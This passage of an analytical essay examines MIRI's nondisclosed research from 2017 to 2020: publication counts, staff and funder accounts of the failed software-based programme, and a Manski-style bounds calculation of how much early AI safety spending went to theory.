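| Year | Entries with Soares, Yudkowsky or Fallenstein as an author | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 | 6 |
| 2015 | 9 | 5 |
| 2016 | 7 | 5 |
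| 2017 | 3 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 | 2 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |

The annual count fell by 14 entries between 2014 and 2019, and these three authors account for 11 of them. Papers by everyone else fell from six to three. This fits a move into private research, but the record would look much the same if the three had spent more time on management, or had worked on the new programme without getting results.

Jessica Taylor and Critch also have no entries for 2018 or 2019. Taylor, the first author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, wrote or co-wrote nine entries from 2015 to 2017, including half of those for 2016. Critch wrote or co-wrote six. Researchers on the machine-learning agenda had left for other projects in 2017, and MIRI was mostly replacing mathematicians who wrote papers with engineers who wrote code. Because of these staff changes, MIRI might have published fewer papers for a few years even without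 a nondisclosure policy.

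## What staff, funders and later statements say about the undisclosed work

The largest known gap in MIRI's public record is the software-based programme it began in 2017 and called its new research directions. MIRI kept the technical details private but described the programme's aims in 2018 and reported on its progress in the next two years. A few people who worked at MIRI have added details. These accounts give a fair idea of the kind of work involved and how it ended, but very little information about the results.

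### Theory or experiment?

Modern neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each of a very large set of numbers in the direction that reduces the network's errors. This works for a wide range of tasks, but nobody designs the finished network's reasoning, and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Nate Soares compared the risk that a trained system will pursue the wrong goal to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy video games and use birth control.

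The new programme's most ambitious aim was to find another foundation for optimization, one that researchers could understand and direct from the start. MIRI wanted it to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but wasn't trying to beat machine learning on speed or ease of use. Soares granted that many ways of pursuing this aim were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed".

MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be completely transparent to a researcher. Early AI programs were often transparent because programmers wrote their rules by hand, and MIRI wanted that transparency without returning to hand-written rules. As an example, Soares said the work might help answer whether there is a way, without loopholes, to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Limiting how hard a program searches would presumably help little if the program could write a second one that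 searched harder.

Soares called the work "empirically grounded" and promised applicants clear feedback on it. But the two examples of feedback were whether one's code type-checks and whether one has a proof, and neither is much like an experiment. A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if its parts don't fit together, for instance if it tries to add a number to a name. Dependent types can express much more detailed properties, such as "a list sorted from smallest to largest". If a function with that output type passes the check, the checker has in effect verified a proof that any list the function returns is sorted, without anyone having to test the function on lists.

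MIRI (2019) told potential applicants that much of its work benefited from experience with dependent types. If most of its results came from such work, they were theoretical even though they consisted of code, because a sceptic would check a proof rather than measurements.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also did most of its technical interviews for engineering jobs, took questions online in November 2019. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he wrote that he spent about half his time on technical work, most of it nondisclosed. He said this work involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs.

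Soares's example of progress a month later was also mathematical. Researchers would notice that, say, order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated, and their theoretical frameworks would become simpler. Order theory studies relations such as "is contained in", where some pairs of things have no order. The set {1, 2} is contained in {1, 2, 3}, but neither {1, 2} nor {2, 3} contains the other. Soares admitted that his description of the progress was extremely abstract.

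Some evidence, however, suggests that the undisclosed work could have produced empirical results. MIRI was building infrastructure to test ideas in software quickly and repeatedly, and one of its stated aims was experimenting with alignment problems. A program written to test an intuition can behave in ways its author did not expect, which would be an empirical result.

The best guess, based on only a few general descriptions, is that the programme was mostly theory, worked out partly in code, with some real experiments. Such descriptions could easily leave out months of running programs. It is much clearer that the programme was not mainly about neural networks. Soares wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused" on them, though it hoped that contact with an active practical field would spark ideas.

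### From steady progress to failure

In November 2018, Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to end soon, and that some hoped it would eventually lead to ways to attack every basic alignment problem on MIRI's list.

A year later the tone was more cautious. In the account MIRI published with its December 2019 appeal for donations, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into reducing confusion rather than producing exciting results, which he had expected sooner. He still thought the work was on a productive track and that such results would come before too long. He added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. MIRI planned to hire around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

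In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as writing that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put this more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected and announcing that MIRI was scaling the work back.

Soares was not sure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, its undisclosed notes could still be useful to another group. If the theory was wrong, an explanation of the mistake might save other people from repeating it. MIRI could not tell in 2020 which explanation was closest to the truth, and outsiders can't tell either.

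The project had also failed by an unusual standard. MIRI thought AI alignment research had to succeed before AGI arrived, and that work moving too slowly to do so was not worth continuing, so a project that would have succeeded after thirty years could count as a failure. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the research, while others moved on to different experiments or left MIRI.

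MIRI's leaders did not conclude from this that they should have done more conventional machine-learning research. They remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, and expected that whatever they tried next would probably not resemble the approaches popular elsewhere.

The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. MIRI had moved much of its operation to more rural areas in March 2020, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in small quarantine groups. They thought this shortened their feedback cycles and led them to run more experiments on the most important questions and to change direction more often. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest of these changes.

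MIRI spent the next few years looking for a different approach. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was an "engineering-heavy" set of research directions. That fits its hiring and growing wage bill, but a programme can employ many engineers and still be trying to answer theoretical questions.

#### How far to trust MIRI's reports

In December 2019, the donor who reviewed AI safety organisations each year gave little weight to MIRI's admission of slow progress, because he thought differences between organisations' reports on themselves mainly reflected how optimistic they were or how eager to sell themselves. A long-time MIRI supporter replied that a somewhat negative report was easier to trust than a glowing one. Without such reports, the supporter would have worried about learning years later that MIRI had gradually come to see the research as doomed,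 and MIRI announced something close to that in December 2020.

The 2020 statement is probably the most reliable of the three. The 2018 account was partly a recruiting pitch, and the 2019 report was part of a fundraising appeal. In 2020, MIRI decided against a formal winter fundraiser, and it had little to gain from announcing that its largest project had failed.

The 2019 report shows how hard it was to judge progress by whether researchers felt less confused. Soares noticed this improvement every week and took it as a sign that the work was on track, but a year later he had given up the work as his main project. The feeling may have been accurate, since understanding a problem better can reveal that it is harder than it looked. But a donor who took it as a sign that major results were close would have been wrong.

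### What MIRI released

MIRI does not appear to have published any technical results from the new programme. Soares found the unpublished solution to the tiling agents problem while working mainly on the new research, but the problem came from the older agenda.

The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 came from other projects and was entirely theoretical. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" is about reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict the evidence well. This can go wrong if none of them is true, which is hard to avoid for a reasoner much smaller than the world it is trying to understand.

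MIRI wrote that it had been running many other research programmes alongside the new one, and that most of that work was also nondisclosed by default. It warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. The failure announced in 2020 therefore doesn't apply to everything MIRI had withheld. Work on agent foundations continued, for instance, and some of it may have gone well in private.

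MIRI made exceptions to the policy for some researchers. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Hubinger wrote that he and MIRI had discussed the policy and agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. According to a comment on his post, the policy was meant for researchers who felt uneasy about publishing, and if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy.

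If MIRI treated the new programme the same way, its silence suggests that somebody involved had doubts about releasing the work. But the researchers may also have thought that the work wasn't worth the time to write up, especially once they had lost hope in it. In that case, the silence after 2020 is weak evidence about whether the results were dangerous.

### How many people worked on it

MIRI has not said how many people worked on the new programme. In 2020 it called the programme its largest focus of the last few years, but this does not necessarily mean that most researchers worked on it. The research team also included people working on agent foundations and on Hubinger's public project.

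Some staff also split their time between research and other work. Shlegeris spent about half of his on recruitment and outreach, including teaching at workshops, managing a retraining programme and once leading a road trip to meet readers of a blog. Counting him as a full-time researcher would overstate his technical work by roughly a factor of two.

Edward Kmett, the highly paid Haskell developer, is even harder to count. After about sixteen months with MIRI, he said his work was mostly peripheral to its research. Some of his projects needed more outside feedback than they could get in private. He sometimes helped with a private project close to his own experience, or offered its researchers software libraries or a different perspective. MIRI valued him for giving its engineering projects some practical grounding, but his own goal was to make programming languages more reliable without making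 them less efficient.

It is therefore plausible that the new programme had eight full-time researchers, the number suggested by MIRI's hiring up to the end of 2019, but none of these accounts confirms it. Counting Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein could raise the number, while subtracting time spent on recruitment and public side projects would lower it.

### What former staff could see

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and led its machine-learning agenda. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive around 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and Taylor learned almost nothing about them.

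MIRI told its researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor also remembered people discouraging her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, on the grounds that serious public discussion of the subject could make AGI arrive sooner.

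Her account suggests that MIRI was keeping a good deal of its research secret about a year before it announced the policy in November 2018, which makes it harder to treat that date as the start of the secrecy.

Soares argued that privacy would help researchers share ideas with each other, but in Taylor's account, secrecy kept colleagues from finding out what the others were doing. MIRI may have changed its practice between 2017 and 2018, or people may have shared ideas freely within each project but not between projects.

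Taylor was not in a position to judge the secret work, because she left in 2017, when the new programme had just started. Her post, published about four years later, is mostly about the harm she believed the social environment around MIRI had done to people. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed her explanation of that harm, but his main objection was not about research secrecy. Soares recalled regular miscommunications with Taylor before she left, which is a reason for caution about her account of private conversations, though she is less likely to have misunderstood a standing rule against asking about colleagues' projects.

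Shlegeris was much better placed, since he worked on undisclosed research himself. But he was still a MIRI employee when he described it, and he warned readers that he couldn't answer many questions. He has done empirical alignment research at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, since mid-2021, according to its page *Buck Shlegeris*. The move is weak evidence of his opinion of MIRI's theory, because MIRI had just scaled back its main private programme and staff had an obvious reason to look for other work.

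Other former staff can speak only about later projects. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa described a year there from September 2022, on a team that began with three people, well after the 2017 programme had stopped being central. Another researcher who had done secretive work at MIRI thought the lack of outside feedback slowed research significantly, and never understood what was supposed to happen once MIRI came up with something good enough. This is first-hand evidence against Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up research overall, but it is one person's impression of a different project, and nobody knows how quickly the same people would have worked in public.

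These accounts agree that MIRI had substantial private research, and the descriptions from 2018 and 2019 agree that it combined mathematics and programming. The accounts are hard to check because MIRI has not released the programme's code or internal reports. The people who knew the most about the programme had started it or were working on it, while former staff who were free to criticise MIRI had often seen less of it.

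### What funders knew

Funders assessed MIRI's public research before the nondisclosure policy, and some were unimpressed. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had outside experts and its own advisers review a selection of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that other research Open Philanthropy might support had more potential to reduce the risks from AI. It still gave MIRI a first grant, and the paper on logical induction later improved the funder's opinion.

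In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI grants, published a personal assessment of MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design, which covers much of agent foundations. Dewey gave the work about a 10% chance of being very helpful and roughly a 25% chance of being applicable at all. He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially work on teaching AI systems to reason by learning from people. He also viewed MIRI's approach less favorably because few AI researchers advocated it.

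Even a probability as low as 10% may justify funding, because research with that chance of preventing a catastrophe may be worth far more than it costs. Dewey also thought MIRI's staff were thoughtful, shared Open Philanthropy's values and had a good track record. A funder can support an organisation for reasons like these while doubting its main research programme.

Dewey's figure did not cover the new research directions, which had only just begun. It may still give some idea of what he would have thought of them, because the new work had much in common with the old. But a working alternative to gradient descent would have had a more obvious use than logical induction, and might have changed a sceptic's mind.

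It isn't publicly known whether any funder saw the undisclosed work. Funders may have learned something about it in private conversations with MIRI, but those conversations would not be an independent review of the research.

Continued funding is weak evidence that the undisclosed work was good. Open Philanthropy had decided on its three-year grant, including the later instalments, before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. The committee votes behind Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant show how much the members thought MIRI should receive, but not whether they had seen any private results. That grant was also for general support, so members could have voted for it because of MIRI's public research, recruiting or staff.

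MIRI received even more in 2020. By December, it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly twice what it counted as that funder's support for 2019, and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term future. By then, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the programme that had been its largest focus for several years.

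## How far the missing research widens the range of answers

Outsiders can't sort MIRI's undisclosed research into theory and experiment, but they can calculate how much it could change the overall balance between the two. Statisticians have a similar problem when some people don't answer a survey. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about a new law, 80 of them reply, and 40 say they support it. Support among all 100 must be between 40%, if none of the other 20 support the law, and 60%, if they all do. That range is 20 points wide because 20% of the answers are missing.

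The economist Charles Manski began developing this approach, the method of bounds, in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) gives the general rule that, with no assumptions about the missing answers, the range is exactly as wide as the share of answers that are missing. A larger survey doesn't narrow the range if the same proportion of people refuse to reply. Economists call a quantity "partially identified" when the evidence rules out some values but leaves more than one.

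### The bounds for 2019

The same rule works for money. Let *T* be spending on research known to be theoretical, *E* spending on research known to be empirical, and *U* spending on undisclosed research. Let *N* be the sum of all three. If none of the undisclosed research was theoretical, theory's share of the total is *T*/*N*. If all of it was, the share is (*T* + *U*)/*N*. So

*T*/*N* ≤ theoretical share ≤ (*T* + *U*)/*N*,

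and the range has a width of *U*/*N*. The midpoint is not a best guess, because nothing in the calculation makes it more likely than any other value in the range.

In 2019 MIRI spent $6.0 million, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Ought together spent $3.0 million. This example assumes, for simplicity, that those two groups' work was wholly empirical and that everything MIRI disclosed was theoretical. If half of MIRI's spending went to undisclosed research, then disclosed theoretical spending (*T*), empirical spending (*E*) and undisclosed spending (*U*) are each $3.0 million, and theory's share of the total is between 33% and 67%. If four fifths went to undisclosed research, *T* falls to $1.2 million and the range is 13% to 67%.

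| Undisclosed part of MIRI's spending | Theoretical share of the three groups' spending | Width of range | Width in a $40 million field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Half | 33–67% | 33 points | 7.5 points |
| Four fifths | 13–67% | 53 points | 12 points |
| All | 0–67% | 67 points | 15 points |

The upper end stays at 67% because that is theory's share if all of MIRI's work, published or not, was theoretical. Treating the other two groups as wholly empirical makes both ends too low. If a third of their spending went to theory, both ends would rise by 11 points without changing the width of the range.

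The last column uses the rough estimate that the whole field spent $40 million in 2019. Even if MIRI had disclosed nothing that year, its research could change the field's theoretical share by at most 15 percentage points.

How other groups spent the remaining $34 million could matter more. If the share that went to theory could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, that uncertainty alone would make the range 17 points wide. This uncertainty doesn't come from secrecy, and someone could reduce it by reading the other groups' papers and sorting them by method.

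MIRI's undisclosed research could determine whether most of the field's spending was theoretical only if theory made up between 41% and 59% of everyone else's spending. Above 59%, theory would have a majority even if none of MIRI's work was theoretical, and below 41% it would lack one even if all of MIRI's work was.

### How much of MIRI's spending was undisclosed

MIRI has not published this fraction, and its statements in November 2018 differ on what the policy covered. Soares wrote that the policy applied to most of MIRI's research. Four days later, in its fundraising appeal, MIRI described it as a policy for the new research directions.

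On the narrower reading, a rough estimate of the undisclosed fraction is 42%, the share of the research team that MIRI's hiring suggests worked on the new directions. If spending was proportional to headcount, this work cost about $2.5 million in 2019.

The broader reading seems closer to what happened, because MIRI wrote in December 2020 that the "bulk" of its other research was also nondisclosed by default. If the new directions took 42% of MIRI's spending and more than half of the rest was also undisclosed, the undisclosed share was above 71%. If the new directions took only a quarter, the share would be above 62%. On this evidence, half is probably too low an estimate for 2019, and four fifths is plausible.

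The 71% is still a rough estimate. MIRI was describing its work over several years and did not say that the undisclosed share of the work took the same share of the budget. "Nondisclosed by default" also allowed exceptions, so MIRI may have released some work under the policy later.

Some of the money did not pay for research. The calculations above divide MIRI's spending on rent, recruitment and administration between disclosed and undisclosed research in proportion to the size of each. If research made up 70% of MIRI's expenses in 2019, as it did on the 2018 tax return, it cost about $4.2 million. Missing research could then account for at most 10.5 percentage points of a $40 million total, assuming for simplicity that the total stays the same.

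### Why the starting date matters

For 2014–2019, the result also depends on when the secrecy began. MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018 and applied it to results found "going forward". But Soares wrote that MIRI had already found it helpful to let researchers have insights first and decide about publication later, which suggests the practice began before the announcement.

An earlier date is also plausible because MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes a significant shift in its research effort that year. One former researcher remembered many secret projects from around then. The table shows the most that could be undisclosed for each starting date, based on the expenses in ProPublica's database and the rough six-year field total of $82 million.

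| Start of secrecy | MIRI's spending from then to the end of 2019 | Part of MIRI's six-year spending | Part of the field's six-year spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $11.8M | 73% | 14% |
| January 2018 | $9.7M | 60% | 12% |
| 22 November 2018 | $6.5M | 40% | 8% |
| January 2019 | $6.1M | 37% | 7% |

(The November figure assumes that MIRI spent money at an even rate during 2018.)

Moving the start of nondisclosure from January 2019 back to January 2018 adds 23 percentage points to the share of MIRI's six-year spending that could be undisclosed. Moving it back another year adds only 13 points, because MIRI was much smaller in 2017. For the field as a whole, the range is at most 14 points wide using the earliest date in the table and at most 7 using the latest.

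MIRI built up the new programme over about two years, so a single date probably doesn't describe the change well. If, for illustration, a fifth of its spending was undisclosed in 2017, half in 2018 and four fifths in 2019, the undisclosed spending would total $7.1 million, or 44% of MIRI's spending over the six years. The range for the whole field would then be about 9 points wide.

Unpublished work from before November 2018 belongs in *U* even if the policy didn't formally cover it, because it makes no difference to someone classifying the research whether MIRI kept a result private under a rule or never found time to write it up. A complete count would also include whatever other groups left unpublished.

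### Money, papers and headcount

The method of bounds works better for spending than for papers because MIRI's tax returns include the cost of undisclosed research. The returns don't divide that cost between theory and experiment, but they do limit how much could be missing.

Readers can classify the papers MIRI published, but they don't know how many more it would have published under a different policy. MIRI listed three papers for 2019, all theoretical. If it withheld three more, theory's share of its output was between 50% and 100%. If it withheld 27, the share could have been as low as 10%.

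If MIRI would otherwise have matched the 17 papers it listed for 2014, then 14 papers are missing and the range is 18% to 100%. But MIRI's output had already fallen well below 17 before the policy. Measuring spending instead of papers requires no guess about what MIRI would have published.

Headcount avoids both problems if someone knows what each person worked on. Suppose eight of MIRI's 19 researchers worked on the new directions and everyone else did theory. Then between 11 and 19 researchers, or 58% to 100% of the team, did theoretical work, depending on how many of the eight also did theory. This range is fairly narrow because researchers are classified by their programme, whether or not they published anything.

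Outsiders don't have a list of who worked on what, however, and job titles are a poor substitute. An engineer might have spent the year writing type-checked proofs, or a mathematician running programs. MIRI (2019) described its management structure as fairly flat and said that individual researchers' own views and tastes largely determined its more mathematical work. Some staff split their time between research and recruitment, and a year-end headcount includes someone who joined in July as a full researcher.

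Shares measured by headcount can also differ from shares measured by spending. In 2019 MIRI paid Edward Kmett more than three times the $128,333 it paid Nick Tarleton, another programmer. Kmett was about 5% of the research team but received 13% of MIRI's wages and officers' compensation. His work on programming languages is hard to classify as either theoretical or empirical AI safety research.

Wages and officers' compensation made up 53% of MIRI's expenses on its 2019 return, although MIRI said that salaries were the vast majority. Payroll taxes and benefits would raise that share somewhat. Even a perfect list of who worked on what would therefore not show how to divide a large part of the budget.

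### Software experiments that serve a theory

Even full disclosure would not show how much of MIRI's work was theory and how much was experiment, because some of it may have been both. Soares hoped to hire people who wanted to attack confusions about alignment with "software and experimentation in a manner that yields theoretical satisfaction".

Suppose a researcher suspects that no simple rule can limit how hard a certain kind of program searches for solutions. The researcher writes a small version of the program and tries several rules on it. The result is empirical, because it comes from running the program. But the program has no other use, and the researcher cares about the result only because it might support or undermine a general theory.

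Now suppose that MIRI had published everything from 2019, showing that it had spent $3.5 million on pure theory and $2.5 million on experiments like this one. The other two groups' $3.0 million is still empirical. Theory's share of the $9.0 million total is 67% if MIRI's software experiments count as theory and 39% if they count as empirical. That 28-point difference is the same as it would be if the $2.5 million had stayed secret.

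A third category, for software experiments that serve a theory, would avoid this problem. Theory would then have 39% of the spending, these experiments 28%, and the other groups' empirical work 33%. Readers would agree on the figures, though they could still disagree about whether the early field was too theoretical.

The third category also helps in assessing the complaint that early AI safety neglected machine learning, since most of MIRI's undisclosed work is probably of little relevance to that complaint. That work did not focus on neural networks, and Soares wrote that the optimization algorithms MIRI was investigating would not be sorting pictures of cats "anytime soon".

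In the simplified example, all of the other groups' $3.0 million went to experiments on machine learning, so such experiments made up at least 33% of the three groups' spending. If MIRI secretly spent as much as a tenth of its budget on them too, their share would be 40%. In a field of $40 million, the same secret spending would add only 1.5 percentage points to their share. MIRI's secrecy therefore creates much more uncertainty about the amount of theory than about the amount of machine-learning research, if Soares's description was accurate.

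### Assumptions that would narrow the range

Worst-case ranges are often too wide to be much use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. The range of 13% to 67% is too wide to show whether most of the three groups' spending was theoretical.

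The usual alternative is to assume that the data are "missing at random", which here would mean that MIRI's unpublished research had the same mix of theory and experiment as its published research. Since the published research was almost entirely theoretical, this would put theory's share of the three groups' spending at about 67%, a single estimate instead of a range.

But the assumption fits MIRI poorly, because the policy applied most clearly to the software-based programme. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments.

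Assuming that unpublished work resembles published work is more reasonable within a single programme. MIRI's published agent foundations work is nearly all theory, and its unpublished work on the same problems probably is too. The same reasoning doesn't work for the new directions, because MIRI doesn't appear to have published any technical results from them.

Assumptions can narrow the range without reducing it to a single number. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes a procedure that starts with the data alone and then adds assumptions, reporting how each one changes the range. The table applies this procedure to the three groups in 2019, and each row keeps the assumptions in the rows above it. The other two groups still count as wholly empirical in every row.

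| Assumption added | Theoretical share |
|---|---|
| None about MIRI's research | 0–67% |
| The new directions took 42% of MIRI's spending, and the rest went to theory | 39–67% |
| At least half of the spending on the new directions went to theory | 53–67% |
| At least a tenth of it went to real experiments | 53–64% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility," conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The last range in the table is only 11 points wide, but it depends on several guesses about research that hardly anyone outside MIRI has seen.

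The 42% is the weakest of these guesses, because not every new researcher worked on the new directions and some existing staff may have done so. The assumption that everything else was theory has better support, because MIRI still called agent foundations a priority in its review of 2018 and most of its published work was of that kind. But MIRI's other research could include programmes that were neither agent foundations nor theoretical.

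People who worked on the new programme mostly described mathematics and related programming, which gives some support to the assumption that at least half of it was theory. But none of them said how the work divided between theory and experiment, so the estimate of half is a judgement based on a few brief descriptions.

MIRI probably ran some real experiments, since that was one of the programme's stated aims. In its 2019 appeal, MIRI said it had found good ways to improve its understanding quickly through experiments. A cautious guess is that experiments made up a tenth of the programme's spending, but nothing MIRI has published establishes even that much.

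The lower end of the final range is sensitive to the size of the new programme. If the new directions took 60% of MIRI's spending instead of 42%, and the other assumptions stayed the same, theory's share of the three groups' spending would be between 47% and 63%, so it might have been slightly less than half.
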